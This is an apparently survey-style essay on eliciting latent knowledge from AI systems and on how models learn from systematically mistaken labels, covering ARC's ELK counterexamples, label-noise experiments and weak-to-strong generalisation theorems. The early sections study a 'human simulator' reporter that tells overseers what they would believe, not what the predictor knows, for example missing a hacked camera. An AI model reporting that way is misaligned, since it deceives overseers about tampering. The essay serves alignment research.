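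Penalising computation time is meant to favour the translator for a different reason. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator could look up the answer, while the simulator has to reconstruct the whole scene in human terms. ARC replies that looking it up might be slow. If the predictor has ten trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, the time needed for translation grows with the predictor, while the time needed to reason in human terms may not.

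Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the others. It works only if the human-style reasoning stays fairly easy. If the training scenes included inference problems that are very hard to solve in human terms, a simulator would need more and more time to solve them from scratch, while a translator could reuse what the predictor had already worked out. Suitable scenes are hard to find, though. The simulator couldn't work out a scene that depends on an encrypted message, but the predictor probably couldn't either, and then the translator would have nothing to reuse.

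The Alignment Research Center held a contest in early 2022 that attracted 197 proposals, and its *ELK prize results* sort most of them by the counterexamples that defeat them. One proposal was to reward varied answers. It starts from two scenes with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen it. The simulator gives the same answer to both because it uses only the video, while the translator gives different answers. So developers might reward a reporter whose answers are hard to predict, or change when the predictor's internal state changes.

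The counterexample is a simulator that seeds a random-number generator with the predictor's internal state. A person watching the video can imagine several situations that would explain it, some more likely than others. The simulator uses the seed to pick one of these and answers as though it were true. Its answers now vary with the predictor's state, as the reward requires, but they have nothing to do with whether the diamond is there.

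All three counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it will. The one against complexity depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours, which is an empirical question about actual networks. Some language models seem to need only a short dictionary to translate between their concepts and ours, at least for simple facts. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) found that simple linear probes usually recovered the right answer from models trained to give wrong ones. This might be harder to do with a more capable system.

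ARC was not especially pessimistic. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. If someone handed ARC a powerful AI without warning, ARC would plan to train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and to distrust any course of action if even one of them reported tampering. This is close to Maxwell's suggestion of keeping several models. The plan relies on there being no obvious reason for a reporter to raise an alarm that a person would not have raised, unless it is drawing on the predictor. That would no longer hold if developers rewarded the reporters for differing from one another, since some might then raise false alarms.

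### Whether the simulator's fault is in its aim

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a 2022 post by Towards_Keeperhood, argues that the problem is a reporter that works out its own answers from scratch without using the predictor's model of the situation. On this view, the name "human simulator" is misleading because it suggests a system that tries to please people instead of telling them the truth. Reasoning like a human is only one way a reporter can work out its own answers. It could also use quite different concepts, answer every question that people can answer, and still fail on harder ones because it didn't learn enough from human-level questions.

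The author imagines a model trained on questions and perfect answers, with no predictor, and thinks it would be more likely to learn to "just figure out the answer" than to predict what people think. To predict people's thoughts, the model would still have to learn to reason like a person, and then take the extra step of attributing that reasoning to someone. The same consideration favours reasoning as the human does in a small circuit. Even so, such a model would fail on questions far beyond its training, however well-meaning it was.

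That correction is useful when the labels are perfect. It explains why a reporter with an entirely honest aim could still miss the theft, and why the solution has to involve the predictor's knowledge. It fits ARC's own example slightly less well, because ARC's simulator uses the predictor's video and ignores only the calculations behind it. The correction is also weaker when the labels contain predictable mistakes. The post concedes that the more human biases show in the data, the more likely a model is to learn to predict what people think. A model of the labellers can match their mistakes, including ones that a reporter working things out for itself would not make.

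### How many mistakes the accurate theory can survive

For most of their report, Christiano and colleagues set mistaken labels aside. They expected that a training method that favoured the translator when the labels were perfect would also tolerate some mistakes. They contrasted this with Yudkowsky's emphasis on the mistakes.

Description length can be used to estimate how many labelling mistakes the accurate theory can tolerate before it loses to a longer theory that predicts every mistake. If the accurate theory is 1,000 bits shorter, it can tolerate about 175 mistakes among 3,500 labels but fewer than 40 among a billion, because each correction takes more bits when it has to single out one label from so many. More data therefore makes the accurate theory more fragile if the supervisors keep making the same predictable mistakes, even rarely. ARC likewise discusses error rates of around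 one in a billion for a training set of a billion labels.

Its appendix on data errors suggests several ways to stay within the margin. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, so that arbitrary differences between reasonable answers no longer favour the simulator. They could train a second AI to point out how the person might be wrong, and leave out any scene where doubt remains. They could also look for the few labels that most influence how the reporter answers disputed questions, and recheck or discard them.

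Searching for influential labels makes sense when only a few dozen mistakes support the simulator. It would help less with the koala classifier, where one photograph in twenty shows the toy. Discarding those photographs would remove the pressure to copy the mistake, but, as with Maxwell's active learning, someone other than the original labellers would have to recognise them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is a newer proposal that deliberately trains a language model under oversight ranging from weak to strong and tells the model which level applies. The hope is that developers can then ask the deployed model for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve, and that it will draw on knowledge no actual evaluator had.

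The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered a similar idea in its contest. Developers would train a reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers and hope that it extrapolates from them to the truth. ARC objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate an overseer who is better than any in the training data but still fallible. Labelling each judgement with the overseer's level prevents the reporter from giving one overseer's answers at every level. But ARC expected that the reporter would then model how the judgements at each level were produced, and might behave badly when asked for a level that no real overseer had reached.

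The koala example shows that the method needs mistakes that become less common as supervisors improve. Suppose casual visitors mistake both wombats and the toy for koalas, while zookeepers mistake only the toy. A model told who supplied each label could learn that better supervisors make fewer mistakes about wombats. But if even the best supervisors always call the toy a koala, the labels contain no such trend for toys, and the model would have to get the right answer from somewhere else.

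## Random errors average out and systematic errors do not

If every zookeeper labels the toy a koala, collecting more labels from zookeepers will not correct the mistake. An accidental wrong label matters much less, because other labels on similar photographs will probably outweigh it. The supervisors' error rate on each kind of input matters most, and the overall accuracy of the labels is a poor measure of it.

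### The probability of each label

The result for two labels also holds for any number of labels. The expected loss on a photograph is lowest when the model's probability for each label equals how often supervisors would choose it. With unlimited data and enough capacity to represent any rule, the model learns those proportions. If supervisors would call a blurred photograph a koala 80% of the time, the model assigns "koala" a probability of 0.8, whatever the photograph actually shows.

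The model can still be wrong less than 20% of the time, because developers usually take the most probable label as its answer. That label is right wherever supervisors choose the correct label more often than any other. With two labels, this means supervisors must be right more than half the time on inputs of that kind.

With more labels, the condition depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose there are K labels, supervisors are wrong with probability e, and every wrong label is equally likely. Each wrong label then has probability e/(K − 1), and the correct one stays ahead as long as

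1 − e > e/(K − 1), which simplifies to e < (K − 1)/K

The limit is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for ImageNet's thousand. But if all the errors fall on a single wrong class, the limit is again 50%, however many classes there are.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that some neural networks can tolerate label error rates up to (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. The theorem applies when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels and the network's learned probabilities converge on the true ones as the data grow. Given enough data, such networks approach the lowest error rate any classifier could have, without special treatment of the noise.

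The condition applies to each kind of input separately, so less accurate labels can produce a more accurate model. Suppose one team of labellers is right only 60% of the time, but its mistakes are equally likely on every photograph. A second team is right 95% of the time, but all its mistakes are on the toy. With unlimited data, a model's most probable answer would be right on every photograph if it were trained on the first team's labels, but on only 95% of them if it were trained on the second team's.

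### A worked example

Most supervisors make both kinds of error. Suppose they choose between two labels. On 90% of inputs they are right 80% of the time. The other 10% of inputs share some recognisable feature, and on these the supervisors are right only 30% of the time. The labels are then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% accurate.

A model with unlimited data learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.8 on the ordinary inputs and 0.3 on the recognisable ones. Its most probable answer is right on all of the ordinary inputs and wrong on all of the recognisable ones, so it is 90% accurate, while the labels are 75% accurate. More labels of the same kind would not make it more accurate, because it would learn the same probabilities from them.

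A model can also answer by sampling, which means picking a label at random in proportion to its probabilities. It then reproduces the supervisors' error rates and is 75% accurate, exactly like the labels. (It would agree with a newly collected label only 67% of the time, because both the model's answer and the new label vary at random.)

Developers can move between these extremes by adjusting a setting called temperature. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

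| How the model answers | Correct on ordinary inputs | Correct on recognisable inputs | Correct overall | Agreement with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 80% | 30% | 75% | 67% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 94% | 16% | 86% | 75% |
| Most probable answer | 100% | 0% | 90% | 79% |
| Always correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Lowering the temperature removes the random errors but makes the systematic ones worse. On the recognisable inputs, the supervisors were right three times in ten, but the model's most probable answer is never right. Scoring the models against new labels would again favour the wrong model, by 79% to 75%.

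### Asking more people

Developers can reduce random errors before training by asking several people to label each photograph and taking the majority answer. Suppose five raters judge each photograph independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

With 25 raters it rises to about 98%.

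But this works only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is still right 70% of the time, but on one photograph in ten they all make the same mistake. A majority of five is then right about 83% of the time, barely less than before. A majority of 25 is right about 90% of the time, and adding more raters won't raise that figure. So a small panel can be almost as accurate as it would be if its raters' mistakes were independent, even when they share mistakes that a larger panel wouldn't remove.

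In the worked example, a panel of five would raise the accuracy of the labels on ordinary inputs from 80% to 94% and lower it on the recognisable ones from 30% to 16%. Overall, label accuracy would rise from 75% to 86%. A model trained on these labels might need fewer examples, but its most probable answer would still be 90% accurate. Similarly, specks of dust in the retinal photographs misled a majority of the ophthalmologists.

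Guan and colleagues found that modelling doctors individually worked better than training on their average grades. Their training set had 126,522 retinal images, each graded by one or more of 54 doctors. A network trained on the average of the doctors' grades was wrong on 23.83% of test images, judged by the adjudicated grades of three retina specialists. The researchers then gave the network 31 separate outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the rest. Each output learned to predict the grades of its own doctor or group, and averaging these predictions reduced the error to 21.86%.

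Learning how much weight to give each simulated doctor reduced the error further, to 20.58%. For each training image, the researchers combined the predictions for doctors who hadn't graded it, then adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades from doctors who had. This gives more weight to a reliable doctor, and also to one whose mistakes differ from the others', because that doctor's opinion adds more to the average.

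The method was trained only to match other doctors' opinions, so it can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them make. If only one doctor recognised a speck of dust, the method would give that doctor less weight. The improvement is real, since the specialists who supplied the test grades took no part in training, but it comes from handling disagreement between doctors better.

### Training on mostly wrong labels

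In 2017, two groups tested how many random errors a network could tolerate. Guan and colleagues had already trained a network on handwritten digits with half the labels wrong, and they raised the share of wrong labels to 80%. The network misread only 8.23% of new digits. Each label was corrupted once, before training began, and then stayed the same, so the network could average out the errors only across different images of the same digit.

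An error rate of 80% is below the 90% limit for ten labels. The correct label still appeared 20% of the time, compared with about 9% for each wrong one. When the researchers made the labels even less reliable, the network's error rate rose sharply past a certain point.

They also estimated the mutual information between a noisy label and the true answer, which measures how much knowing the label reduces uncertainty about that answer. A correct label for one of ten equally common digits carries 2.3 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), while a label that is right 20% of the time carries 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 of the noisy labels should be worth about 1,148 correct ones. In practice, training on about 1,000 correct labels gave results similar to training on the noisy ones.

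In the worked example, which has two equally common labels, a supervisor who is right 30% of the time provides exactly as much information by the same measure as one who is right 70% of the time, because anyone who knew about the tendency could reverse the answers. The labels on the recognisable inputs therefore carry information about the truth, but the model can't use it without other evidence that the supervisors are usually wrong on those inputs. A small set of trusted labels could supply that evidence.

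In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correct labels and added a fixed number of randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a small convolutional network (a kind suited to images) still read more than 90% of handwritten digits correctly. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 for each wrong digit. The network learned to read the digits from a lead of roughly one percentage point.

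Their results on harder datasets followed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a large network was 85% accurate with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, the true class was among a network's five most probable answers about 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues explain this by how the labels' effects combine within each batch of training examples. Among images of the digit 3, the random labels push the network towards every digit equally, so their effects roughly cancel. The correct labels all push towards 3, so their effects add up. The cancellation is more complete in a larger batch. In an experiment on the digits, noisy labels reduced accuracy less as the batch grew from 32 images to 256.

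The researchers also simulated an infinitely large batch. They trained on correct labels only, but added a term to the loss that represents the average effect of random labels. This term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any wrong answer. Accuracy then didn't fall as the simulated noise increased.

The errors on the toy would not cancel out in this way, because every photograph of it pushes the network towards "koala". A larger batch would only make that push steadier.

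Noise does reduce accuracy when data are limited. With ten random labels per correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in total) to reach 90% accuracy on the digits. With fifty, it needed about 10,000 (510,000 in total). The researchers also note that, for a given amount of training data, correct labels always gave better results than noisy ones.

Their most relevant experiment for systematic errors used uneven noise. Each correct label was accompanied by twenty noisy ones, and the researchers gradually increased the frequency of one wrong digit until it was as common as the correct one. In one version, the wrong digit was the one that networks most often confuse with the correct digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two labels were almost equally common. Favouring an easily confused digit did slightly less harm than favouring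 a random one.

In all of these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit or class but not on the particular image. Images of a 3 might often be labelled "8", but no particular kind of 3 was always mislabelled that way. The experiments therefore did not test the kind of mistake that the toy example represents.

### Whether the noise experiments count against item 20

In an online debate with Wentworth, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that these results count against Yudkowsky's item 20, the claim that the best explanation of human answers also predicts their systematic errors. A mistake such as raters often calling a 1 a 7 follows a short, regular rule, so it is the kind of error item 20 describes. Turner said that if item 20 were right, a network's own errors should rise noticeably as the mistake becomes more common, but they hardly rose.

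Wentworth replied that Rolnick and colleagues had always kept the correct label at least as common as any other. If raters call 20% of the 1s a 7, a network should learn to give a 1 about a 20% probability of being a 7. Its most probable answer is still "1", so its accuracy should barely change. When the two labels become equally common, accuracy should fall to about 50%. Wentworth read the graph as showing this drop, from nearly 90% when the correct label was slightly more common. He expected that accuracy would have fallen almost to zero if the researchers had made the wrong label more common.

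Turner also pointed out that a network's outputs are just numbered slots that people name. If most images of a 1 are labelled "7", any successful training method will assign them to the slot called "7". In Turner's view, a network following the majority label therefore does not by itself confirm item 20.

One objection to Wentworth's account is that accuracy fell too fast. If a network only needs the correct label to be the most common, its accuracy should stay flat as random labels are added, but on ImageNet it fell steadily. The proportions weaken the account further. With five random labels for each correct one, the correct class is still about 200 times as common as any single wrong class, and the network only had to include it among five guesses.

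One suggested explanation for the fall in accuracy was that the network had too little data to learn to ignore the noise, and the paper's results support this. The number of correct labels stayed the same as the noise increased, so the fall was not due to losing them. Given enough data, networks trained on the digits reached similar accuracy at every noise level, and in the simulation of an infinite batch the fall disappeared. That simulation used a small network on an easy task, so it doesn't prove that ImageNet would behave in the same way. But the objection seems to show that training was far from the limit that Wentworth's account describes.

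Wentworth has the stronger argument about what the experiments test. Item 20 matters most where the mistake is the most common answer, and the experiments went no further than a tie between the mistake and the correct answer. Turner's point still means the danger is narrower, because raters can have a strong and entirely predictable tendency to make a mistake without changing the model's most probable answer. Scoring only that answer also can't show whether a network has learned the tendency, which may appear only in its probabilities. Wentworth thought the experiments had little bearing on the question either way.

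### Chess players who blunder in different ways

The chess models outplayed the people they learned from by nearly always playing their most probable move. They needed to do this because choosing moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities can't beat the best player. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can beat the best player at a low enough temperature if and only if its most probable answers are better, on average, than that player's.

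They describe two cases in which this happens. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. In the other, several experts are each reliable in one area and guess at random elsewhere. The correct answers then agree with each other, while the random guesses are spread across different answers, much as in the experiments with digits.

To see where the chess models gained, the researchers analysed 100 games that one of them played against Stockfish. For every position, they compared the model's move at a temperature near zero with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's evaluation, the model's average chance of winning was 39.95% after the low-temperature moves and 37.80% after the sampled ones. This gain of about two percentage points came mostly from large gains in a few positions. The model also chose the move Stockfish ranked first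 29.6% of the time at low temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

The researchers suggest that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at a key moment, and that different players make different mistakes. On this view, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who sometimes errs at random, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. That would explain why the model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 showed no gain.

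As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves were least varied in the games that included players rated up to 1500. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because players can agree on a good move or on the same bad one. The measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat.

### When the experts write about what they know

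Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to language models in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using facts about invented people and places. They simulated up to 100 experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, and trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on short paragraphs based on those beliefs. Because the names were made up, the model could not have learned the answers from other text.

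When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts, the model's most probable answers were right more than 80% of the time. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts'. The experts' false beliefs were random and independent, so this experiment matches the worked example with the recognisable inputs removed.

Abreu and colleagues say that a majority vote is unreliable when people who know little about a subject share the same misconceptions. But people who know the subject may write more about it. The model learns from the number of statements rather than the number of people making them, so a minority can supply the most common answer. If visitors always call the toy a koala, zoologists always label it correctly, and zoologists provide 60% of the labels on photographs of it, the correct label will be the most common one even if there are more visitors than zoologists.

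For two experts, a and b, the paper gives a condition that must hold if the model is to beat both of them:

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, g is the probability that a piece of text about that question comes from that expert, and E is the average over questions. On average, whoever knows more about a question must also write more about it. Suppose two experts are each always right about a different half of the questions and always wrong about the rest. If each writes 80% of the text on the half they know, a model that only samples from the text will be right 80% of the time, although each expert is right only 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' proof about sampling doesn't rule this out, because they assumed every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

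In the experiment, the model's answers were almost perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. But each expert's false beliefs were random substitutions, so the experiment didn't include a misconception that nearly everyone repeats.

The researchers also asked questions that no single expert could answer, because each required two facts known to different experts. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Because the experts made no mistakes in this experiment, the result shows that a model can combine facts from different sources, but not that it can correct an error they share.

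### Votes among models

Developers can also take a majority vote among a model's own sampled answers, which approximates its most probable answer. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a test of this on puzzles that ask for the best move, using diffusion models, which generate pictures or video by gradually removing noise. Taking the most frequent of eight answers raised a video model's accuracy by 10.4 percentage points. With guidance, a technique that makes the samples more alike, an equivalent vote gained only 2.7 points, because voting changes little when the samples already agree, whether or not they are right.

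The same problem can arise when models produce labels for one another. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that train on their own answers, after several models vote on which answers to keep. On problems unlike those in the training data, voting worked less well when all the models shared the same generated answers than when each had its own. Giving a single model five times as many of its own answers didn't make up for the lack of a vote, and did worse than giving it fewer.

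### Mistakes that people really make

People's errors follow patterns, unlike those in the experiments with digits and invented facts. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and concluded that these errors were mainly systematic. For example, people are more likely to mislabel a tiger as a cheetah than as a CD player.

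A pattern like this doesn't have to mislead a model. If people label most tigers correctly, "tiger" is still the most common label for them, and the occasional "cheetah" only lowers the model's confidence. The model's answer changes if people usually give the label "cheetah" to some recognisable kind of tiger picture, perhaps one where the animal is half hidden in long grass. You can't tell from the error rate for the whole class whether such a group exists.

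Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, trained classifiers on human labels that contained mistakes. The labels came from CIFAR-N, which adds three sets of human labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The three sets were 81.9% to 82.8% accurate when judged by CIFAR-10's original, cleaner labels. All thirteen classifiers were more accurate than that, scoring 84.5% to 90.0% on photographs kept out of training. Ordinary cross-entropy training gave 85.0%, and most of the higher scores came from methods designed for noisy labels.

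Networks trained on clean labels do much better than this on CIFAR-10, so the human mistakes reduced accuracy. The scores don't show how much of the reduction came from shared mistakes and how much from having too few labels to average out the random ones.

The classifiers' mistakes differed noticeably from the annotators', but the classifiers could still have learned every tendency the annotators shared. A single annotator's mistakes include many slips that no classifier would repeat, so the overlap would be low even then.

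The classifiers made similar mistakes, even when Liu and colleagues trained them on different annotators' labels or gave them different network designs. A second classifier was therefore of limited use as a check on the first. A simple system that combined a classifier with a person did better than any pair of classifiers, even though the people were less accurate than the classifiers.

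## How a learner's limits can filter out systematic errors

When all the labellers make the same mistake, a model copies it only if it can represent the mistake and trains long enough to learn it. Wentworth and Yudkowsky assume both conditions in their argument. Since 2024, theorists have calculated what happens when one of them fails, mostly for models simple enough to solve exactly.

In this work, the labels usually come from a smaller or less well-trained model, called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. A fixed model gives the same answer every time it receives the same input, so all its errors are systematic, even those that began as random noise in its own training labels. When the student nevertheless becomes more accurate than the teacher, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation.

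### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose people guess the weights of koalas from photographs. On average they get the weight right, but they guess 0.17 kg too high for koalas with thick fur and 0.17 kg too low for those with thin fur. They also guess 0.26 kg too high when the koala sits on a thin branch and 0.26 kg too low when it sits on a thick one. If each case is equally common, and fur, branches and weight are unrelated, the average squared error is about 0.10, with 0.03 from the fur and 0.07 from the branches.

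The student is a pretrained network whose internal features measure the animal's size and fur but not the branch. Training adjusts only how the network combines these features into a guess. To match the labels as closely as possible, the student learns the true weight and the mistake about fur. It can't learn the mistake about branches, because nothing it can compute depends on the branch. Its error is therefore 0.03. The remaining disagreement between the student and the labels, called the misfit, is 0.07.

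The general result follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let f be the truth and e the supervisor's error, so that the labels are f + e. Assume that the functions the student can represent form a linear space, which means that any weighted sum of two of them is also in the space, and that f is one of them. Now split the error into e₁, the part the student can represent, and e₂, a remainder whose average product with every function in the space is zero. Training with squared loss finds the function in the space closest to the labels, which is f + e₁. With E for the average over inputs,

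supervisor's error = E[e₁²] + E[e₂²]

misfit = E[e₂²]

student's error = E[e₁²] = supervisor's error − misfit

For the koalas, that is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version that requires only that the set of functions be convex, meaning that any blend of two members, such as 30% of one and 70% of the other, is also a member. Under this condition, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

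To see why, let w be the supervisor's function and s the member of the set closest to it, which is what the student learns. A small step from s towards the truth f stays inside the set, because the set is convex. That step can't bring the student closer to w, because s was already the closest. Written out, this means that E[(f − s)(s − w)] is zero or more. Squaring f − w = (f − s) + (s − w) and taking the average gives

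E[(f − w)²] = E[(f − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(f − s)(s − w)]

The left side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit. The last term can't be negative, so the supervisor's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

If the student's features also measured the branch, the student could match every one of the supervisor's guesses. The misfit would be zero, and the student's error would be 0.10, the same as the supervisor's. A koala classifier that can represent the exception for the soft toy could likewise match its labels, including the wrong ones. The protection comes from the student's inability to represent the supervisor's mistakes, so it weakens as students become more capable, unless those mistakes become harder to represent at the same rate.

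Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on artificial data and on three datasets of measured molecular properties, such as how well molecules dissolve. For the molecules, the student was a 12-layer network with extensive pretraining, and the teachers were two-layer networks with very little. The student's gain over each teacher was close to the misfit. For one property, they listed results for eight teachers of different sizes. The formula's maximum for a student's error is the teacher's error minus the misfit, and the student with the lowest maximum was also the most accurate. However, its error was 1.07, above its maximum of 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded their maximums. The formula assumes unlimited data and a student that can represent the truth exactly. A second theorem relaxes both assumptions by adding error terms, which shrink as the data grow and the student's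 best approximation to the truth improves.

### When the student misses part of the truth

A large misfit can also mean that the student has become less accurate than its teacher. If a koala's weight really were related to the branch it sat on, perhaps because heavy koalas avoid thin branches, a student that couldn't see branches would discard correct information along with the mistake. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their models so that the better one became the teacher, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student lost. The larger model wasn't always the better one. When pretraining data were scarce, a two-layer network learned more useful features than an eight-layer one, and the larger network gained nothing from the smaller one's labels.

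*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact formula for how much a student gains over its supervisor when it can represent only part of the truth. The gain is E[e₂²] − E[f₂²], where e₂ is the part of the supervisor's error that lies outside the student's linear space and f₂ is the part of the truth that lies outside it. The student is therefore more accurate than its supervisor when the error it filters out is larger, in mean square, than the truth it misses.

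A developer can't tell from the labels alone which of these is larger. In one of Li and Cai's examples, u, z and v are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The student can represent weighted sums of u and z but can't use v. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, so the student learns 2u + z and the misfit is 1. If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor was right about v, and the student's error is 4.25 compared with the supervisor's 3.25. If the truth is −½u − v, the supervisor was wrong about v, and the student's error is 8.25 compared with the supervisor's 11.25. The inputs, the labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell which one applies even with unlimited unlabelled data.

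The same formula explains why a more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student. Suppose a second group guesses koalas' weights with an error of 0.05, all of it from fur. A student trained on their guesses copies the whole error and ends at 0.05. The student trained on the first group's guesses, which had twice the error, ended at 0.03. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures could arise if the student had an unavoidable error of 2 and the supervisor's error consisted of a part worth 4 and a part worth 1. The student would inherit the small part in the first situation and the large part in the second.

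When developers combine several supervisors, the standard ways of weighting them, by their accuracy or by how their errors overlap, can be far from the best for a particular student. They may give almost no weight to a supervisor whose errors are large but wouldn't affect the student. Li and Cai prove that a modest number of correct labels can be enough to choose the weights, and that the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how many features the student has. Their proofs require the student's answers to be a linear function of the labels it is trained on, so they don't cover fine-tuning that changes the features, or even choosing new training settings for each mixture of supervisors.

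### Koala labels and cross-entropy

Unlike a weight, "koala" is a category, and developers normally train on categories with cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result on misfit to this case, but with an unusual training objective. Ordinary training on the labellers' proportions q lowers the KL divergence D(q, p), where p is the student's probability. The theorem instead covers training that lowers D(p, q), with the two swapped. The student's cross-entropy against the truth is then lower than the labellers' by at least the D(p, q) that remains after training.

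The swap makes a large difference for the toy. When labellers always write "koala", q is 1 and D(p, q) is infinite unless p is also 1, so the student would have to copy them. The theorem avoids this by requiring the teacher's probabilities to lie strictly between 0 and 1. This assumption is reasonable for a small model that reports its confidence, but less so for people who are certain of a wrong label.

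The theorem also needs a convex set of functions. A standard classifying layer doesn't provide one, because the average of two such classifiers usually isn't another of the same kind. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student blend k classifiers, and they add an error term to the theorem that disappears as k grows. In their experiments on text and images, the gain tracked the misfit well with about 100 classifiers. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary cross-entropy training.

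### Stopping before the student learns the error

A student that could copy its supervisor exactly may still do better if training ends in time. In a linear model, gradient descent learns each direction, meaning each independent combination of features, at its own rate. Suppose the labels call for a weight a on some direction and the model's weight starts at zero. Every step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, and the fraction is larger for directions along which the training inputs vary more. With many small steps, the weight after time t is

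a(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is the rate for that direction and t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

Suppose the truth lies along a direction that the student learns at rate 1, and the supervisor's error lies along one that it learns at rate 0.01. At time 10 the student has learned over 99.9% of the truth and about 10% of the error. By time 1,000 it has learned both. The table gives the student's average squared error when the truth has an average square of 1 and the supervisor's error is 0.10. The last column gives the results with the two rates swapped.

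| Time | Truth learned | Error learned | Student's error | Student's error with the rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.135 | 1.020 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.919 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.040 | 0.235 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With the original rates, stopping at time 10 gives a student about a hundred times as accurate as its supervisor. With the rates swapped, the student learns the error first and is never more accurate than the supervisor.

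A model may well learn an easily described error first. Suppose labellers call any grey animal among eucalyptus leaves a koala. Leaves fill much of the picture, while the difference between a koala and a wombat may come down to a few details around the ears and nose. A network could learn to respond to leaves long before it learned those details, so stopping training early would preserve the labellers' mistake and keep the network from learning to tell the animals apart. Tyre's suggestion that a system learns simple lessons before it models its raters helps only if the simple lessons are correct. A pattern that is easy to describe in English also won't necessarily be learned quickly by a particular network, because the speed of learning depends on the network's features.

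Choosing when to stop training is also hard. In both versions of the example, the student's disagreement with the supervisor falls throughout training, so the developer cannot find the best stopping point using held-out labels from the same supervisor. The developer needs some correct labels or knowledge of how fast the student learns the truth.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) showed that stopping a student's training early can be enough for it to outperform its teacher. Both are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the second. They differ only in how many units they have. The teacher trains on the true answers until it does as well as its size allows, and the student then trains on the teacher's answers. The result does not require the student to be unable to copy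 the teacher. A large enough student would copy it if training continued indefinitely.

Early stopping can reduce the error only so far, because the teacher's output doesn't contain the whole truth. When a teacher has minimised its squared error, its remaining error is uncorrelated with its output. If the truth has an average square of 1 and the teacher's error is 0.10, the teacher's output is 0.9 times the truth plus a part uncorrelated with the truth. The missing tenth of the truth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the uncorrelated part contributes 0.09. A student that filtered out all of the uncorrelated part would still learn only 0.9 times the truth, leaving an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's.

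Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three-quarters of this square. This lower bound doesn't apply if the student's second layer starts from pretrained values instead of zero, since those values may already contain some of the information that the teacher's answers lack.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found that stopping the student's training at the right time can reduce its error to the order of the square of the teacher's error. They assume an infinitely wide student and a target with a single degree of complexity, which is roughly how rapidly the answer varies as the input changes. The right stopping time depends on that degree, which a developer might not know. If the target mixes several degrees, the parts can need incompatible stopping times, and the gain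 may be smaller. The theorems apply to an approximation of the networks, which agreed closely with the paper's simulations.

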